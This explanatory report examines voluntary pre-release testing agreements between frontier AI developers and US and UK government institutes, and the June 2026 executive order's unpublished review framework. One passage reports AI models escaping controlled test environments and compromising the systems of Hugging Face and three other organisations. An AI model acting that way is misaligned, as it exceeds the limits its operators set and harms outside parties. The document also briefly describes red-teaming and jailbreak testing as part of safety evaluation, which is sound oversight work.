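# Agreements between AI developers and government safety institutes, and whether a developer can rely on them before releasing a model

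## Government safety institutes and testing before release

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models have signed voluntary agreements with government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. The agreements allow government scientists to test a new model before customers can use it, which is called pre-deployment testing. A company may enter or leave these agreements without legal penalty.

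Suppose a company has given its model to one of these institutes. The institute's scientists have had it for three weeks and raised no objection, and the company plans to release it on Monday. Its executives might conclude that the government has in effect given permission, that the institute thinks the model is safe enough, or at least that no official will order it offline a week later, since officials had the chance to object before release. The executives could be right about one of these conclusions and wrong about the others.

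### What the institutes look for, and why before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides when to release it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee distinguished frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. This also makes it risky, since a model that can repair a bank's software can probably look for security flaws in it too. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks.

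Testers measure what the model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards hold. For the first measurement, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency that houses the US institute. For the second, testers use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model or its safeguards fail. They worry most about finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. Judging the product takes both measurements, because the risk depends on what an attacker could do with the model as well as how easily they could get past its safeguards.

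Governments want to test models before release mostly because of what can happen afterwards. In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders and attackers alike, so a few weeks' head start is valuable. The Commons committee pointed out that such discoveries protect key services only when operators can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. Governments also fear that a model will give would-be attackers expertise they lack in biological and chemical weapons. The committee cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. Some releases also cannot be undone, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, anyone can keep and run a copy.

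Testing before release is less suited to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped controlled test environments in July 2026 and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the models with internet access. Because these incidents happened during testing, an institute that examines a model shortly before its public release may be too late to prevent this kind of harm. This is one reason the Commons committee listed weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap.

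### The US institute and its three names

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to November 1. The department placed the institute inside NIST and gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models, helping to develop testing standards and providing test environments for researchers.

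After a change of administration, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced plans on June 3, 2025, to turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He presented the change as a break with regulation and told innovators that they would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI kept the testing role. The Department of Commerce made it industry's primary point of contact in the government and asked it to establish voluntary agreements, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

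The institute's third name comes from an executive order of late September 2026. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* reports that the order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. For now, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. NIST's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new wording in a version dated September 30, 2026. The institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move.

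The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the 2025 remit, apart from the change from "AI" to "SI" and small edits to the references to other NIST units. The examples of risk are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not listed, although the wording leaves room for other risks.

None of the renamings gave the institute power over a release. NIST, which houses the institute, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists the provisions of the US Code that authorise NIST's work, but the institute has no statutory basis of its own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, notes that Congress has never codified the institute's responsibilities and that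 nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to its staff. The institute may sign agreements, run tests, draft guidelines and share what it learns, but it cannot demand a model, delay a launch or fine a developer.

Congress has considered giving the institute a firmer legal basis without giving it the power to regulate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced a bill in June to establish the institute in law. The draft of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), expressly denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority."

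### UK AISI

The British institute was also founded in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations and count similar bodies in ten other countries. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, so it warrants some caution, but the Commons committee also called the institute's expertise internationally recognised.

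UK AISI has no more legal power than its American counterpart. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill. The Commons committee said that UK AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. Britain's position is harder still because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. After press reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes his caveat that a country reliant on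 someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Four relations between a state and a product maker

"The government tested it" can describe very different arrangements, and an outsider who hears the phrase may well picture the wrong one.

A government may be a research partner, whose scientists study the product with the maker's engineers. Both sides learn something, and the maker alone decides what to sell and when. Or the government may be an adviser, whose staff recommend changes that the maker is free to reject. An adviser's silence is slightly better evidence than a research partner's that the product has no grave fault, because an adviser who saw one would probably mention it. The maker still has no verdict it can cite.

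A certifier compares a product with a written standard and attests that the product meets it, as a testing laboratory does when it allows its mark on an electrical appliance. Certification therefore needs a pass mark, and there is no agreed one for frontier models. Of the ten gaps the Commons committee identified in the British framework, it listed first the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". This threshold determines which models receive special handling, but it is not a pass mark.

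Finally, a state may act as a licensing authority, in which case the law forbids release without the authority's permission. Medicines work this way, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some administration officials had likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. The June order rules out this role, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

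A bill in Congress gives an idea of what licensing would involve. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, so official silence would have a legal effect. Silence has no such effect under a voluntary agreement, because the developer is already free to deploy.

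Formally, both institutes are research partners and advisers. NIST's announcement of May 2026 describes collaborations, "targeted research" and voluntary product improvements, but does not mention approval. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the Commons committee's plan for Britain, under which UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a separate regulator would have the power to delay or prohibit deployment.

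The institutes also advise their own governments, which a developer could easily underrate. Evaluators from across the federal government may take part in the American tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the US institute convenes on AI and national security. The institute must also coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Some of those bodies have powers that the institute lacks. A developer that shares a model with the institute as a research partner is therefore also indirectly informing officials who may act on what they learn.

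### What a developer might be relying on

Reliance here means acting on the belief that an institute's involvement gives a developer permission, endorsement or protection from later action. A developer could also use the test results alone, without assuming any of these.

The most modest form of reliance is on an institute's technical findings. For example, the institute reports that a jailbreak works, and the developer accepts the report and fixes the safeguard. This requires competent testers with enough time and the right version of the model, but no legal authority. A developer can rely more on a report of a weakness than on a failure to find one. A working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but if testers find none in three weeks, the safeguards may be strong, the test may have been too short, or the model may have changed after the testers saw it.

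A developer that relies on approval goes further, because it believes that the institute has judged the model fit for release. It may want to tell customers so, or write it into the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. But neither institute can approve a release, and if no law requires permission, the lack of an objection does not amount to permission. The lack of a public complaint is also poor evidence that the tests found no problems, because the institutes depend on developers' goodwill, and testers who hope to see the next model have some reason to keep their criticism private.

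The most ambitious belief a developer can hold is that, because one office has seen the model and not complained, other offices will leave the release alone. Relying on that would require a promise from somebody able to bind those offices, and the June order contains none. Section 5 preserves the legal authority of every department and agency and creates no right that a private party could enforce against the United States. Those disclaimers apply to the order, and the institute's agreements are separate documents with their own terms. But events in 2026 suggest that the risk is real. According to Transformer, the US institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline under export controls, which came from the Commerce Department, the institute's parent.

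## What the agreements with the US institute say

The US institute has announced testing agreements with five developers. It announced those with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, when it was called CAISI. None of the five texts appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on two press releases, a few remarks by spokespeople and news coverage.

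Developers that signed an agreement can read it to see what the institute owes them, but customers, investors and most members of Congress cannot.

An official press release is good evidence for the terms it mentions. If NIST announces that the agreements allow classified testing, they almost certainly do, because the companies know the text and would notice a false claim. The release is poor evidence about what else the agreements contain, because a press office may leave out a clause that is dull or awkward. A press release also cannot give a developer any rights, so a company probably cannot rely on a promise that appears in the announcement but not in the agreement.

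Readers have reason to be more cautious with news reports, because a small change in wording can make a voluntary step sound mandatory. In June 2026, the South Korean newspaper Herald Business wrote that under the June 2 executive order companies "must" allow the government up to 30 days to evaluate a new model, but the order makes this voluntary.

### From safety research to national security

NIST's August 29, 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes a separate memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would study how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely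 with its British counterpart.

The Biden administration had already collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* points out that the new agreements went further because they let government staff review the models.

The 2026 agreements came from an administration with different priorities. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) links them to the Trump administration's July 2025 pledge to work with technology companies to vet models for national security risks. When the 2026 agreements were announced, NIST said that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy document.

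The changes made in the renegotiation are not public. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* that the US authorities had not specified them. But the emphasis of the announcements shifted from safety research in 2024 to national security in 2026. The 2026 announcement does not contain the word "safety", and it lists international AI competition among the things the government wants to understand.

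This is only weak evidence that the terms changed. The 2026 announcement also omits the cooperation with the British institute, although NIST had earlier described evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that CAISI completed with UK AISI. Some of the other differences may also come from a new press office's wording more than from new contract terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the institute's core function had stayed largely the same.

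The renegotiation shows that the terms can change within two years, after an election unrelated to the developers' models. NIST noted that the 2026 agreements leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when AI is advancing this fast, but developers have less reason to plan a release around a term that may change in the next round of talks.

### What the institute may test, and with whom

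Both rounds of agreements cover access to models before and after release. The 2024 memoranda provide a "framework" for access and the 2026 agreements "enable" evaluation, but neither term obliges a developer to hand over a model by a particular date. The institute may continue testing after release and may find problems it missed earlier, so a developer cannot assume that evaluation ends at launch.

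No public document requires a developer to supply a version with weakened safeguards. NIST wrote only that developers "frequently" do so. If testers get only the version meant for customers, the model may refuse their questions, and its score then reflects its refusals as well as its abilities. Such a test can establish a minimum level of capability but not a maximum, so anyone relying on the result needs to know which version the testers had.

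The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST gave no reason, but a likely one is that some of the best test questions are secret. Testers need to know the right answers to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the government may not want to show those answers to a company. The developer's engineers who lack security clearances may get only a general account of what went wrong, which makes the problem harder to fix.

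Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, but NIST did not specify who receives it. Some of it may reach the developer, or it may stay among the agencies as advice on what to test next.

The announcement does not mention any limit on what the visiting evaluators may do with their findings when they go back to their own agencies. The agreements may well contain one, and a developer's lawyers would be wise to check.

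NIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both described concrete security improvements they made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations. This suggests that, in practice, the institute tells developers about serious weaknesses. The 2026 announcement calls such product improvements "voluntary", so a developer may still decline them.

### The count of more than 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, which shows that the agreements lead to actual testing. We cannot tell from this total how many models it tested before release. NIST gives the figure right after a sentence about pre-deployment and post-deployment assessments and other research, so the total may include all of these. One model may also account for several evaluations, such as one on cybersecurity and another on biology.

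It is also unclear whether every evaluation took place under an agreement. CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but DeepSeek is not among the announced partners. If all 40 evaluations did take place under the agreements, the rate would be about two a month since August 2024. The authorities have not named the models, as Mediafax noted, so a developer cannot use the total as evidence that its own model was tested thoroughly.

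### The legal form, and whom it can bind

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, and remained so after the renegotiation. Axios quotes a spokesperson who called the two partnerships "ongoing" and said that they "reflect updated MOUs". The form of the other three is less certain. NIST and Microsoft call them just "agreements". They are probably memoranda as well, since the institute would have little reason to use different forms of agreement with five similar companies, but no official has confirmed this.

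A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, without giving either the right to sue if the other doesn't do it. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding" and contrasts them with SB 1047, a Californian bill then before the governor that would have penalised violations. This is a journalist's description rather than wording from the memoranda, but it fits what the term usually means.

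However, a document called a memorandum can still contain a few binding clauses among many that only state intentions. Confidentiality clauses are the most likely to be binding, because a company that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off will want enforceable protection for its trade secrets. The parties may have put that protection in the memorandum or in a separate non-disclosure agreement.

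Federal laboratories also use cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts for joint research. They typically settle who supplies staff and equipment, who owns any inventions and how the partners protect confidential information. Microsoft's plans to build test methods and datasets with NIST would suit such a contract, but nothing public shows that the company signed one. Even if it did, a research contract would be unlikely to include a promise about releasing a product.

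Who signed the agreements matters more than their legal form. Even if every line were binding, the agreements would bind only the parties, and an institute within NIST cannot waive powers that Congress has given to the Defense Department or to the officials who run export controls.

### Seven promises to look for

The table compares seven promises that a developer might hope for, or fear, with the public record. "Denied" means that official wording contradicts the promise. "Absent" means that the announcements cover the subject but do not include the promise. "Unknown" means that the announcements do not cover the subject, so the agreements may or may not include the promise.

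| Possible promise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum testing period | Unknown | The announcements give no number of days |
| A duty to submit every model | Absent | NIST refers to "major new models" in 2024 and to "AI models" in 2026 |
| A verdict on the model | Absent | The institute measures, researches and gives feedback, with no pass mark |
| A government veto over release | Denied | Product improvements are "voluntary", and the June 2026 order disclaims any preclearance requirement |
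| Publication of results | Absent | NIST reported over 40 evaluations without naming the models |
| A duty to warn the developer | Absent | In 2024 the institute "plans to provide feedback" |
| Protection from other agencies | Absent | Other agencies may join the tests, and NIST mentions no limit on their later actions |

The announcements don't specify a testing period, so under their wording a developer that hands over a model the evening before launch has still given access before release. If testers report no problems after one night with a model, we learn almost nothing about whether it has any. The June order's window of up to 30 days does not fill this gap, because it belongs to a separate framework and sets only a maximum.

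Someone has to decide which models count as "major new models", and presumably the developer decides first. A developer might reasonably treat a modest update as minor and skip the test, even if the update lets the model use new tools and makes it much better at breaking into computers. If the agreements define "major", the definition is not public.

The firmest entry in the table is that the institute has no veto over releases, although neither announcement states this explicitly. The evidence for it is the word "voluntary", the institute's lack of regulatory power and the June order. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases in May 2026, but that the reviews could shape how and when new models reach the public. This seems right, because a company that wants to keep the government's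 goodwill may delay a launch if an official sounds worried, even though the official has no veto.

A duty to warn would be the most useful of the promises missing from the agreements. Without one, a developer that hears nothing cannot tell whether the testers found no weakness or found one they could not discuss with uncleared staff. The institute has good reasons to pass on what it can, and the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic show that it has done so. But it only plans to give feedback. A developer could treat silence as evidence that the testers found nothing serious only if the institute committed to reporting every serious finding before the release date.

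A developer can have good relations with the institute and still be in a dispute with another part of the government. Anthropic had been a partner of the institute for over a year when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's renegotiated agreement with CAISI as existing alongside this "separate and hostile" relationship, with two lawsuits unresolved at the time. The dispute was about military use, not a model release, so it does not show that testing leads to trouble.

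The Action Plan, which the renegotiated agreements are meant to reflect, instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, according to the same report. A government evaluation may therefore give regulators evidence against a developer rather than shield the developer from them. Whether regulators may use findings from the institute's confidential tests depends on unpublished terms.

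### What each side gets

The government gets an early look at what new models can do. Insurance Journal reports that officials want to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a tool is in wide use. Even if the developer changes nothing, agencies can start patching their own systems sooner. The tests also help officials judge how American models compare with foreign ones.

The agreements give developers expertise that they would struggle to hire. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company's own testing is not enough for national security risks, because the necessary knowledge is "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft and NIST plan to improve adversarial assessments, which test a system for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse it and ways it can fail. They will also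 develop shared datasets and procedures so that other teams can repeat a test and get comparable results.

Microsoft is promoting itself here, but it claims fairly modest benefits. It expects to use what it learns in designing, testing and deploying its systems, and does not present the agreement as clearance for any product. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was similarly specific in 2024, when he told Jackson that the collaboration would strengthen the company's ability to find and reduce risks before wide deployment.

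OpenAI seems to have wanted influence as well. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Jackson that he looked forward to informing best practices and standards, and hoped that the work would offer a framework for others to build on. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level". Jackson took this as a dig at the Californian bill. If Jackson is right, a voluntary federal agreement was attractive partly because it strengthened the case against a compulsory state law, a benefit that a developer gets by taking part, however its model performs.

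### Who stood outside

In June the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and that the government was pressing it by email to submit its models. Tom's Hardware had written after the May announcement that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but that count left out Meta, which had released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, a month before that announcement. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relays the Times report, quotes a Meta spokesperson who expected the company to sign soon. Herald Business reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson called such talks "standard practice".

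Meta's only explanation for the delay is that it was working through the details. The Next Web suggests that a company spending so heavily on AI has reasons to keep its newest designs to itself, and mentions a breach that had put Meta's training secrets at risk. Both are plausible explanations, but the article offers them as context and has no evidence of Meta's motives. It also calls the reviews voluntary "at least in name", because the government had just shown with Anthropic that it would act against a model already on the market. Developers may therefore feel that it would be unwise to refuse such an agreement, even though they are free to.

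Meta did join other companies at the White House on August 4 to discuss the framework that the June order had called for. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement. But accepting the framework is separate from signing an agreement with the institute. Meta had also belonged to the institute's consortium, a broad membership group, since its early days, so the company can be listed with the institute without giving it any right of access to Meta's models.

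Neither Meta nor the institute appears to have announced a signed agreement since June. Meta released Muse Wonder in October. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta's own assessment could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reaches the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With protections in place, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. An outside tester could usefully check that judgement, and one may have done so privately, since neither a developer nor the institute has to announce a test.

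Nvidia also attended the August meeting, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, but it is not among the five announced partners. The Chinese developers whose models come closest to the American frontier are not partners either. The institute's evaluation of DeepSeek suggests that it needs no agreement to test these developers' models once they publish the weights, but it cannot start before then.

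## The June 2026 executive order, its unpublished framework and the launches that followed

Since June 2026 American developers have had a second route for showing a model to the government before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to design it. The route exists alongside the institute's testing agreements, but security agencies run it, and the order does not name the institute.

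### What the order sets up

The text in the Federal Register requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to build a classified process for testing a model's cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Before designating a model, the director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director (who runs the White House office for cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. NIST's director advises on the design of the process but is not on the list of people to consult about a given model. The institute's scientists could therefore spend weeks examining a model under their own agreement and have no guaranteed say in its designation.

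The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

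The order's period of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Forlini and many news reports instead describe it as a review before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the order's wording and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself as the first partner. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release, so a launch could take well over a month from the day the developer hands the model to the government.

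The partners come first because the order is mainly about cyber defence. It directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The 30 days therefore serve partly to test the model and partly to give defenders a head start. Officials who raise no objection in that time may have spent most of it fixing the government's own systems, without forming a view of the model's safeguards.

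The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance covers only its section on frontier models. Officials cannot use the order as legal authority to block a launch, but they keep any power to do so under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risk. It also said that developers that do take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and their own red-teaming results, and that the federal systems holding the answers could become a target for attackers.

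### The May draft

The White House had planned to sign an earlier version in May. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House canceled the signing over concerns that the order would interfere with innovation, and that Trump worried about losing ground to China. PBS reported that he signed the June version without a ceremony.

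BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences between the draft and signed orders. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

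The shorter window mattered most to developers, since a three-month delay hurts a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. The second change gave NIST, and through it the institute, a formal way to give its views on the scheme's design. BGR did not list the disclaimer of licensing among the differences, so the May draft probably contained it too. If so, the May dispute was about how long a voluntary review should last, and the White House had not originally planned a compulsory one.

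### A finished framework that stayed private

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been completed by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The three companies submitted their edits jointly, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The order had asked officials to design the framework with developers, so this consultation followed procedure. But the companies with the most advanced models helped write the rules for reviewing those models, and their smaller competitors did not see the draft.

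A wider group of companies saw the framework at the staff-level meeting at the White House on August 4. It is unclear what they committed to. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both could be true if the companies accepted the plan informally and signed nothing. On the day of the meeting, Forlini could not establish whether the text was final.

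The administration then decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources for the decision and reports that only companies in the process would receive the details. The order classifies the benchmarks but does not require the framework to be secret. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that the fact that a document is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

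Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government bodies for the framework's text on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Later that month, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Semafor reported. Signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes it.

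The lawsuit led the White House science office to release 132 pages in mid-September, but nearly everything except the names of two officials was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government withheld every record in a second batch, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

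The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that list. Bot Mutiny is a minor news site, but its account is specific and rests on a document that Protect Democracy posted. The framework is a seven-page Word file dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages leave little room for detailed procedures, so officials probably decide many matters case by case.

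The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which implied that the text was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official who made the remark may have been imprecise. When asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a May 24 draft of the executive order and withheld that too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, and the framework was still unpublished by early November.

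While the framework remains private, the administration has made two public announcements. On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits, and on October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn away from the government scrutiny ordered in June and towards what Trump called "self-policing", but does not suggest that the accord replaced the framework. The new force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027, so a developer planning a spring launch should allow for the framework changing by then.

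### What the press reported of its contents

Outsiders know about the seven pages only through people who attended the August meeting or heard about it from attendees. These people spoke to reporters anonymously, and several had an interest in how the framework was perceived. Their accounts agree on the main points, though some of the reporters may have spoken to the same people.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The definition seems narrower than the order's because it excludes open models. But it may cover more risks, because the order refers only to cyber capabilities, while national security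 risks could include help with biological weapons.

The exclusion of open models is consistent with the administration's support for them, but it fits poorly with the reasons for testing before release, since a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. An American developer could avoid the review of a very capable model by publishing the weights, though few companies would give away their most valuable product to release it a month sooner.

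Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the exclusion in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He said the framework was a way to cooperate before release and was "never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right that Chinese developers would not volunteer, but that does not explain why American open models are exempt.

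Some open-source developers are also unhappy with the exemption. They told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", although the framework gives no approval, as far as anyone outside can tell. If that happens, developers that take part would benefit commercially from a misunderstanding and would have little reason to correct it.

At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late makes the findings more useful because testers see roughly what customers will get. But it also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find, and more reason to launch regardless, since it may already have booked computing power and briefed customers.

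Various administration officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. A developer may therefore receive several opinions but no official answer. If the NSA has concerns that the Treasury does not share, the developer cannot tell from the public documents whose view prevails.

The reports are least clear on who may use the model during the review. Axios wrote that the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a heavy burden, because AI companies use their unreleased models for research and programming. But the order's security and insider-risk requirements apply to the government's access, so the employees could just as well be government officials. I lean towards the second interpretation, because it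 needs no new restriction on the developer.

### An imaginary launch under the public rules

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. It plans to release the model to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 45. The table shows the timeline for this launch, based only on the order and the press reports.

| Day | Step | What is public | What the developer has to guess |
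|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | It asks whether the model is covered | The NSA director decides, using classified benchmarks | Where the threshold lies and how long the answer will take |
| 0 | It gives the government access | Access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days | Which agencies will have the model and what they may keep |
| 1 to 30 | Officials test the model | Several agencies take part, and no pass mark is public | Whether they will report what they find |
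| 30 | Trusted partners receive the model | The developer and the government choose them together | Whether officials can reject a name, and whether foreign customers qualify |
| 45 | The public receives the model | The order creates no permission requirement | How long partners should have it first, and whether another agency will object |

The first delay could come before the 30 days of government access begin, because they apply to models that are already covered and the order sets no deadline for the NSA director's answer. If the answer takes ten days and the government then uses its full 30, partners get the model 40 days after the developer first asked. If partners then have it for two weeks, the public launch comes 54 days after the developer first asked. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider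 whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. That advice is sensible, but a careful developer would allow for more than 30 days.

The wording gives the developer some control over the end date. The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer *plans* to release the model to partners, so officials who start late do not automatically gain extra time. The developer can keep to its date, although it may not want to if the NSA has asked for another week.

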